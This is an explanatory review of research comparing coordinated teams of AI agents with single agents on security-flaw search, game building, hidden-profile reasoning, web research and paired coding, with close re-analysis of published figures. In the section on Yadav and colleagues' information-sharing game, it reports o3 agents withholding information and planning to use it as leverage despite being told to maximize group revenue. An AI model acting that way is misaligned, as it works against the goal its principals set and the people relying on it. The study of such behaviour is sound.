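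## Anthropic's comparison of coordinated and separate agents in a software search

Park and colleagues tested sharing mostly on a single model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar comparison on two models, using the task of finding security flaws in software. The paper also describes several other experiments on how agents interact.

The coordinated team had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could post on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent, the arbiter, decided whether each submission was new and valid. Anthropic compared the team with its standard method, in which separate agents each search an assigned section of the code without communicating.

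The team of coordinated agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and wrote 27 million tokens. Separate agents on the same model found 21 and wrote 6.5 million.

### How a thirteenfold lead shrinks

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws, but it also wrote about four times as many tokens. Anthropic reports that the team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens.

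Anthropic also told the separate agents to look in the core directories of each project, while the team could look anywhere. Roughly half of the team's finds were outside those directories. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on these figures.

| Comparison | Team | Separate agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| After 6.5 million tokens each | about 64 | 21 | 3.0 |
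| After 6.5 million tokens each, core directories only | about 32 | 21 | 1.5 |

Anthropic concludes that the two methods "seem comparable" in tokens per find within the core directories. The team is still somewhat ahead in the last row's estimate, but that estimate relies on the imprecise figure "roughly half" and on only 21 finds by the separate agents, so the difference could be due to chance.

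The last row may understate the team's advantage, because it excludes finds from outside the core directories but still counts the tokens the team used there. If half the tokens went on that wider search, the team's lead within the core directories would be about threefold again. On the other hand, the token counts cover only what the agents wrote, not what they read, and an agent on a forum with 44 others has a lot to read.

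It is harder to say whether the wider search should count as a benefit of coordination. Anthropic could have let the separate agents look outside the core directories too, without giving them a forum. But 45 identical agents with a free choice and no way to talk might all have started in the same place. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a coding project the same name. Assigning each agent a section of code prevents this kind of duplication, so the separate agents also had some coordination, which people did in advance. Park and colleagues gave both groups the same task and the same allowance per agent. An equivalent comparison here would need a third group of 45 agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

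The separate agents found 21 flaws, and the team also found 12 of them. Anthropic calls the two methods "largely complementary", but this overlap is more than half of the largest possible. The separate search added nine flaws to the team's total and used 6.5 million tokens. At its usual rate, the team would have found about 64 more flaws with the same number of tokens.

### A weaker and a stronger model

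Anthropic repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. R&D World (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scores 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and Mythos Preview scores 77.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, they score 49.8% and 56.8% without tools.

| Flaws found | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| By the team | 41 | 266 |
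| By separate agents | about 14 | 21 |
| By both | about 3 | 12 |
| Team's total divided by separate agents' total | about 2.9 | 12.7 |

The raw totals are a poor guide to how the benefit of coordination changed between the models. On these totals, the team's lead rises very steeply, from about 27 flaws with Opus 4.8 to 245 with Mythos Preview. But matching removed most of the lead for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic doesn't give the core-directory count for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 figures are approximate readings from Anthropic's graph.

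Much of the difference between the two teams may come from the models' own skill at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, its effort to scan important software, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.8. The separate agents in Anthropic's experiment improved much less, from about 14 finds to 21. Perhaps their assigned directories held them back, or perhaps the stronger model made better use of the forum. The published comparison isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

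A count of flaws also has no maximum score to limit gains, as most benchmarks do. If teamwork doubled the number of flaws every model found, a model that finds 10 alone would gain 10 and one that finds 100 would gain 100, although the teamwork was equally effective in both cases. For counts like this, the ratio of flaws found with teamwork to flaws found alone is a better measure of coordination than the difference.

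### The prediction that coordination will win

Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialization and coordination "will dominate over uncoordinated brute-force search." It gives no date and does not say how much better models would have to be.

The best support comes from how the coordinated agents behaved during the search. They built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw and moved to wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. These habits could help more in longer searches and with better models. The steady rate of discovery is also some support, because a search that finds the easiest flaws first should slow down. But the rate would also stay steady if there were a very large number of flaws to find, and Anthropic has no discovery rate over time for the separate agents, whose finds have no clear order in time.

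Within the core directories, then, the result was closer to a tie, so the prediction goes beyond it. The evidence is also narrow. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that all the experiments used Claude models and that Anthropic published them as a blog post without a paper, appendix or code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, offers some indirect support. A team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed. Both teams used more tokens than the single agent. These results don't test the prediction directly, because they compare a team with one agent, while the prediction compares coordinated agents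 with separate ones.

The software search was also an easy case for coordination because if one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on. Anthropic expects coordination to be much harder when agents depend on each other's work, and it tested this in its next experiment.

### Building a game together

Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed roles such as programming and play-testing, and a third put one agent in charge as CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference.

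Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the team merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is high when agents contribute to files that other agents mostly wrote.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Few of the 876 opened by 80 agents | Worked on the same files, but changes often conflicted |
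| Opus 4.6 | Few of the 980 opened by 80 agents | Worked on the same files, but changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 | Most | Very little |
| Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

The older models interfered with each other's work, and the problem grew worse in larger teams. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping almost entirely to their own files. This is sensible when a project divides cleanly, but it doesn't help with the parts that agents have to build together. In terms of Amdahl's law, these models became better at using the divisible share of a job but did not enlarge that share.

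Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of it merged. It was the newest of the five models but not the strongest, at least in security work, where Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 ranks it below Opus 4.8. So the ability to work on shared code may depend more on how Anthropic trained a model than on its general capability. A graph of coordination against release date would show a clearer trend than one against capability, and readers could easily mistake the first for the second.

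Every team's game still had a baffling interface and did not run at human speed. The share of merged changes measures how smoothly a team works, not how good its game is. Anthropic also reports no single-agent game for comparison, so the experiment shows that newer models cooperate more smoothly but not that they gain more from cooperating.

Agents have done interdependent work more successfully in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two Anthropic projects to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. In the first, Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Dozens of agents then succeeded in 11 days, directed by a researcher and using a specialized platform that kept a map of the statements still to prove.

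In the second project, 1,000 agents running an early version of the newer Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first team. They worked without the platform or a researcher to steer them, and coordinated through an ordinary database. The better model probably explains some of the improvement, but the second team also had a head start, including 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first had already proved. Both projects used teams, so the improvement between them doesn't measure the benefit of coordination.

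### Putting scattered facts together

Agents can also depend on each other for information. Psychologists study this in people using "hidden profile" tasks, where the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice and each group member has a private fact that helps reveal the right one.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and that the hotels there are ready. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge if those two agents share what they know and someone puts the two facts together.

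Anthropic ran 400 trials per model in which groups of four agents did tasks of this type with two options. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

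Anthropic describes this as performance that "scales with model intelligence". The figures look more like a jump, with one model far above the rest. Part of the jump may come from majority voting, which works like the pass marks in the debate over emergent abilities. If the four agents voted independently and needed at least three correct votes, raising each agent's accuracy from 53% to 82% would raise the group's accuracy from 36% to 85%. Agents that have just discussed a question don't vote independently, so the real effect of voting is probably smaller.

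Li and colleagues found no such dependable link with capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 tasks. After discussion, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, did better than others, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

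The two results may be compatible. The models that Li and colleagues name, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, are considerably older than Mythos 5, so their tests may cover a range where extra capability makes little difference to groups. But one model above that range is weak evidence for a threshold, especially when it comes from a different company and was tested on different tasks.

Anthropic also found that newer models are better at judging what others tell them. In the test, one agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Hidden-profile tasks also require someone to volunteer the missing fact. Li and colleagues found that agents could use such facts once they heard them but rarely looked for them.

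Even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than one agent with all the information. If one agent can have every fact, the coordination benefit on these tasks is negative for every model Anthropic tested, though much less so for Mythos 5. Groups make more sense when the facts have to stay apart, for example because each agent serves a different user. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found in *Worse Together* that groups did worse than one agent serving everyone in that setting too.

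Better instructions, as well as stronger models, can improve such groups. Li and colleagues substantially raised the scores of several model families by giving agents a simple set of communication rules. If weaker models can catch up this way, the capability level at which groups start to succeed will depend partly on their instructions.

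## One agent against a team, from older models to those of late 2026

Researchers have compared single agents with teams since GPT-3.5, so we can follow the comparison across generations of models. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao et al., 2025) was an early report that the benefit of teams shrinks as models improve. It covered 15 tasks, including programming, mathematics, travel planning and financial analysis, and models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

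Gao and colleagues base part of their case on a comparison between gains that designers of agent teams had published for older models and new results from better models. That comparison is shaky because the test conditions changed along with the models. For example, they could not reproduce the published advantage of one team of coding agents, and they rewrote its prompts. The paper also misprints one of the older gains as 10.7 points, although the two scores differ by 20.7 points.

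The appendix gives the number of problems each model solved alone and in the same kind of team, which allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows the gains, in points, for two generations of one Google model. On the four coding benchmarks, one agent analyzes the problem and another writes the code. On the two mathematics benchmarks, three agents answer separately, read a summary of each other's answers, and then answer again.

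| Benchmark | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | Gain from the team | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 26.1% | +9.5 | 62.9% | −0.6 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 38.9% | −11.3 | 47.4% | −1.4 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 61.4% | +3.4 | 79.6% | +1.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 82.9% | +0.6 | 90.2% | +3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.2% | −0.4 | 93.8% | +0.8 |
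| AIME (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | +5.0 | 25.0% | +13.3 |

The two largest effects on coding, a gain and a loss, almost disappeared with the newer model. Another experiment may explain why. Gao and colleagues cut off the analyst's message at various points before passing it to the coder. Only about the first quarter of the message improved the results, and stronger models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote good code without any message. A model that doesn't need a plan gains little from a good one and is perhaps harmed little by a bad one.

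AIME is the exception, and the only benchmark with a third Gemini model. Out of 60 problems, the team raised the score from 10 to 13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 15 to 23 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 53 to 55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefit in points rises and then falls, but the share of failures removed rises throughout, from 6% to 18% to 29%. The invented example at the start has the same ambiguity, although the 29% here is based on only two problems out of seven.

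The largest gain in the appendix, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise on HumanEval from 40% alone to 74% in a team, appears to come from an error in the baseline. Alone, it solved only 65 of the 164 problems, while the small model Llama 3 8B solved 107. On MBPP, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone solved 475 of 500 problems, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, solved 431. Scores this erratic probably reflect something other than ability, such as how the test software read the model's answers. Starting the curve at GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore makes the gain from teamwork on HumanEval appear to fall more steeply with model capability than the evidence supports.

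Gao and colleagues also had single agents write 30 small programs, such as chess and Sudoku. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, succeeded on 24, compared with 10 for a team called ChatDev and 11 for one called MetaGPT. But the team results came from an earlier study, and at least some of those teams ran on GPT-4o. The comparison shows that a new model can replace a team of older ones, but it doesn't measure how much Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain from working in a team.

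### Six team designs on one model

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every setup had the same tools and ran three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks.

| Setup | Score | Difference from one agent, in points | Tokens relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | – | 1 |
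| EvoAgent | 79.70% | +3.05 | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | −1.71 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | −1.96 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | −7.33 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | −8.06 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | −8.76 | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' instructions, beat the single agent. About two thirds of its gain came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% and the single agent scored 78.3%. Without BBH, its lead shrinks to about 1.2 points.

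The three worst teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so their losses may come partly from doing less work. That can't explain the loss by ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss the answer. In one run, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

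These results mostly agree with capability saturation, since the single agent scored above 45% on all ten benchmarks. But the right team could still help a lot on certain tasks. ChatEval raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 22 points from a baseline of 63%. This may be because a second agent can easily check whether an answer obeys an instruction.

Both studies tried debate on AIME problems, with opposite results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, three debating Gemini 2.0 Flash agents beat a single agent by 13 points. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-4.1, debate scored 27.8% and the single agent 48.9%. The most obvious difference is the token budget. Gao and colleagues' debate used about 20 times as many tokens as the single agent, counting each output token twice. Fu and colleagues' single agent could keep working and run Python code,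 and it used 62,000 tokens per problem, almost as many as the debate's 67,000. The models and some of the problems differ too, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, much of the gain in Gao and colleagues' experiment could have come from comparing the team with an agent that stopped early.

Fu and colleagues also ran the six teams with two different models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and reading files. The single agent scored 37.6% with GPT-4.1 and 30.9% with Qwen3-32B. Three of the six GPT-4.1 teams beat the single agent, and the average team was 1.3 points better. All six Qwen teams did worse than the single agent, by 9 points on average. The model that was better at the task gained more from teamwork, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues concluded. The results also contradict the 45% rule, which would predict a benefit for the Qwen teams because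 of Qwen's low baseline. Each setup ran only once, but noise is unlikely to explain why all six Qwen teams did worse. A model probably needs some minimum ability to do its part in a team before the team can help.

The software that runs the agents can matter more than any of these differences. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which lets a lead agent create others as needed. This setup solved 66.7% of the GAIA tasks with about a ninth of the tokens that their own single agent used. They did not run a single agent in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from teamwork.

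### Varying reasoning effort instead of the model

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. If more thinking makes a model better at the task, changing this setting changes its ability without changing its training.

The agents built 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Other agents then tested each application by clicking through it in a browser, and the score is the average share of tests that an application passed. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to up to five others at once. Both leads received the same short instruction to divide the work, delegate it, combine the parts and check the result.

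| Model and effort | Alone | Team | Gain in points (95% interval) | Share of failures removed | Cost per application, alone and as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | 33% | $1.22, $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | 13% | $4.82, $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | −4% | $4.08, $9.10 |
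| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | 33% | $23.77, $122 |

Only the first gain is statistically significant (p = 0.005). It belongs to the setup with the lowest baseline, as saturation would predict.

Extra effort raised the score of Sol's single agent by 11.4 points, while the benefit of a team fell from 7.3 points to 1.4. If we treat the team's gains at the two effort levels as independent, the 95% interval for this fall is about 0 to 12 points, so the evidence for it is borderline. Opus's single agent scored slightly lower at maximum effort, so the experiment didn't vary its ability as intended. The benefit of a team rose by 3.7 points for Opus, but the corresponding interval is about −2 to 9.

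These four comparisons can't show the shape of a curve, since each model supplies only two points. Each setup also ran only once, so the apparent benefit for Opus at maximum effort may just reflect an unlucky run by the single agent. Reasoning effort is an imperfect substitute for capability, since thinking longer doesn't give a model the knowledge or skill at delegating that a better model might have.

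The study is more informative about cost. Sol's medium-effort team cost $1.85 more per application than its single agent, and that money could have bought the single agent more thinking. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5% at the team's price of $3.07, while the team scored 84.9%. Most of the team's 7.3-point gain therefore disappears when the single agent has the same budget. If extra thinking brings diminishing returns, as it often does, a single agent at an intermediate setting would score above that line, and the team might have no advantage.

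The team was faster, however, taking 11.9 minutes compared with 38.4 for the single agent at maximum effort. In one case, a single agent using a better model scored higher than a team of weaker agents and cost less. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol's maximum-effort team scored 90.4% for $8.54.

Vals AI found that the two leads managed their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel workers within minutes and tested the result itself. At maximum effort, this cut the median time from 38 to 28 minutes. Opus's lead usually began by specifying how the parts would fit together, then ran builders and testers in successive groups. Because much of this work happened in sequence, its maximum-effort team took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for the single agent.

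Most of the teams' extra cost came from reading, because every worker has to reread the specification and its own earlier work each time it acts. At maximum effort, Opus's workers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. An Opus team's cost therefore grew much faster than its score.

### Anthropic's scores for successive Claude models

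Developers sometimes publish scores for one agent and a team on the same test, as Anthropic has for several Claude models. In the earliest result, from 2025, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from Anthropic's account of its research system. This result is the most striking but the least informative, because the gain can't be converted into percentage points without the underlying scores. If the test has a maximum of 100%, the single agent can't have scored above 53%, so it had plenty of room to improve.

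Anthropic's later system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, give actual scores. The table's score for a single Opus 5 agent and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and date | Test | Alone | Team | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Internal search test | 74.8% | 92.3% (lead and workers) | 17.5 | 69% |
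| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | BrowseComp | 84.3% | 85.4% (five agents) | 1.1 | 7% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | BrowseComp | 84.3% | 88.5% (lead and workers) | 4.2 | 27% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | BrowseComp | 90.5% | 93.6% (ten agents) | 3.1 | 33% |

The first row of this table comes from a different test, so the difference between 17.5 points and 3.1 doesn't show that the gain from using a team declined steeply. On BrowseComp alone, the best team's gain in points fell slightly between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the share of failures it removed rose slightly. The best team was also a different kind each time. Differences this small between two models don't establish a trend in either direction.

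None of these comparisons gave the single agent and the team equal compute. The Opus 4.8 lead agent had no token limit, while the single agent could use 10 million tokens. The five-agent team was limited to 5 million in total, but Anthropic reports that teams generally used more tokens than single agents to reach the same score. For Opus 5, cost rose with the number of agents. Since token use explained most of the variation in BrowseComp performance in Anthropic's 2025 analysis, some of the gains in the table probably come from extra searching.

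### Better leads

The Opus 4.5 test contains a more useful comparison, because Anthropic changed the lead and the workers separately. The lead could not search the web itself, so it divided the question, handed out the parts and combined findings that might conflict. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the workers, a team scored 66.5% under a Sonnet 4.5 lead and 85.4% under the stronger Opus 4.5. Changing the workers made less difference. Under an Opus 4.5 lead, teams scored 87.0% with the small model Haiku 4.5 as workers, 85.4% with Sonnet 4.5 and 92.3% with Opus 4.5.

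This is some of the best evidence that stronger models coordinate better, since the 19-point difference comes from the lead alone. It supports the idea that better delegation could make the benefit of teams grow with capability. The evidence would be stronger if the published figures also gave Sonnet 4.5's single-agent score as a number, because if Sonnet scored much lower alone than Opus, the gain from teamwork could be similar for both models. The result differs from the Google and MIT experiment with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, where a weak lead and weak workers did about equal harm. The lead in that experiment had fewer workers and a different job, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

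### Teams that mainly save time

In the 2026 system cards, the clearest benefit is speed. On BrowseComp, five Opus 4.8 agents took a fifth as long as a single agent with the 10-million-token limit. With Opus 5, Anthropic measured speed-ups of 5.6 times for five agents and 5.9 times for ten, so doubling the team saved little more time. Splitting one agent's work among five can make it at most five times as fast, so the single agent must have done more work in sequence than the team did, for example by searching for longer.

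ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding programs, gives a rough idea of whether newer models can divide more of a job among agents. Three Opus 4.8 agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports that five agents were twice as fast as one. Under Amdahl's law, these speed-ups imply that the Opus team could divide about 67% of the work and the Fable team about 63%. These figures give no sign that the newer model could divide more. However, the Fable figure includes the time agents spend waiting for each other, and the description of the earlier method doesn't mention waiting time.

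The final scores on ProgramBench follow a slightly different pattern. With Opus 4.8, the single agent and the teams reached similar scores near the end of the run. With Fable 5.1, the team whose lead could create workers as needed finished with the highest score. A single Fable 5.1 agent passed 87.6% of the hidden tests in Anthropic's separate single-agent evaluation, so a team had little room to improve.

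The speed-up from using a team also depends on how hard the questions are. Anthropic sorted all 1,266 BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. A team of five Opus 4.8 agents was no faster than one agent on the questions those models always got right, but was typically about three times as fast on those they got right less than half the time. If more of the questions become easy for later models, even the time saved by a team could shrink on this benchmark, while remaining large on harder searches.

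## When agents must cooperate as equals

A team avoids many problems of cooperation when a lead agent assigns the work and collects the results. The problems return when the agents are equals and each has something the others need, such as half of a map, one of two changes to the same program, or a claim on a shared budget. On such tasks, a single agent that has everything usually does better than the team, so the coordination benefit is negative. The main question is then whether the loss shrinks as models improve.

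### Sharing information for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which cooperation should be easy. Ten agents built on the same model play for 20 rounds. They start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. Agents can ask for pieces without penalty, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so it loses nothing by helping. The researchers instruct every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

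The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever the others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 × 2 × 20/2). A simple program that followed this strategy finished 204. Of the eight language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

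Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange at a time to test whether the low scorers were unable to play or unwilling to share. In one version, a program requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. As remedies in the ordinary game, they also tried explaining the best strategy in the instructions and giving agents a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece they shared. The table gives scores as a percentage of the program's total. The last two columns are calculated from the published changes.

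| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Strategy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
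| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

When sharing was automated, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini all scored above 90%, so they could clearly play the game. When requests were automated instead, all three scored below 20%, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to withholding. The private reasoning of o3 supports this explanation. In 39% of its entries, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Although the game involves no bargaining, one o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip".

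The method is imperfect, though. Automating the requests cut o3-mini's score from 50% to 17% and GPT-5 mini's from 39% to 19%, when doing a task for the agents shouldn't make a team worse. In the ordinary game, o3-mini's agents answered 95% of requests truthfully. The automation must have changed how these models behaved, perhaps because it produced so many more requests. For o3, the bonus is better evidence of unwillingness than the automation is, because it almost tripled the score without telling the agents anything new about how to play.

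Yadav and colleagues measured general capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Across the eight models, the correlation between these ratings and the score was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The o3 result shows that a strong model can cooperate badly, but the experiment can't rule out that stronger models usually cooperate better.

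### Two halves of a maze

In that game, agents only had to pass pieces of information along. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on a task where two agents also had to build a shared picture of a maze. Each agent sees the six-by-six maze with half the squares hidden, and the two views together show all of it. The agents must agree on every move, and nobody tells them how to describe what they see. The score is roughly the share of the route they complete, so a pair that reaches the exit scores 1.

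For comparison, Davidson and colleagues also gave a single agent either the whole maze or both half-maps. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the whole maze, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all the models did worse when two copies had to work together. In one pair, a Grok 3 agent gave each position as row then column, while its partner put the column first. The start and the exit were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which read the same either way, so the mismatch wasn't obvious.

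Stronger models mostly did better on this task. Pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 agents 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents 0.39. Since the maximum is 1, working in a pair can't have lowered o3's score by more than 0.12. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. But there were exceptions to the overall trend, such as Grok 3 Mini, whose pairs scored 0.90 and beat pairs of the larger Grok 3. The strongest models may have come close to the maximum because the mazes were small, and they could fall further short of it on harder mazes.

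When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by listing every square with its coordinates and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini opened by vaguely suggesting that the two models share what they could see near the start. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead.

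A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the score of two GPT-4.1 mini agents, even though o3 saw only half the maze and took no further part. Bringing in o3 later helped less if the weaker agents had already been talking for longer. A mixed team may therefore benefit more from having the strong model start the conversation than from keeping it there throughout.

### Two features and one program

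*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on ordinary software work. Each of its 652 tasks consists of two new features for an open-source program. The features are compatible, but the code for them usually overlaps. Two agents write one feature each in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes fit together and the combined program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

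Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent working alone. Two weaker Qwen models lost fewer percentage points when paired, but they had fewer to lose because they did much worse alone. Khatua and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of solo performance that pairs retain.

Letting agents send messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. They agreed on who would edit which lines, but often not on what the code should do. In 42% of the 50 failed runs that Khatua and colleagues read closely, the main cause was that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning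 its partner that a planned edit would cause a conflict, but the partner made the edit anyway.

These failures probably don't occur just because the work is hard to split or because the agents can't write the code. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

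In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to pass, as in the chain of hand-offs. But the measured decline is steeper than it would be if the agents succeeded independently, each with the same probability. In that case, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four.

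Pairs of agents using a newer model have since come much closer to the performance of a single agent. CooperBench (2026) reports that in a May 2026 run, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents solved 51% of the tasks and a single agent solved 56%. However, these agents could also pull in each other's code while they worked, and they ran in different software, OpenAI's Codex. On a sample of 50 tasks, working in a pair lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 4 percentage points in Codex and 14 in another agent program. So it's unclear how much of the improvement since GPT-5 comes from the model.

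### One agent for each person

Agents that write code together share the goal of a working program. Paliskara and colleagues instead studied agents that each serve a different user, and compared them with a single agent serving all the users. The four settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group bookings such as a shared food order.

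In one example of the shared budget, four researchers have overnight jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's tests are for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa says her experiment can wait until Friday. Somebody has to stop the less important jobs before they use up tokens without finishing.

Paliskara and colleagues created 25 such scenarios but excluded three for Claude Opus 5 because of technical errors. On average, one Opus 5 agent serving all users achieved 64% of the best possible result, and a team with one agent per user achieved 30%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. With a team instead of one agent, the stronger model lost more percentage points (34 compared with 20) but kept a slightly larger share of its solo performance (47% compared with 38%). Which model seems to cooperate better again depends on the measure.

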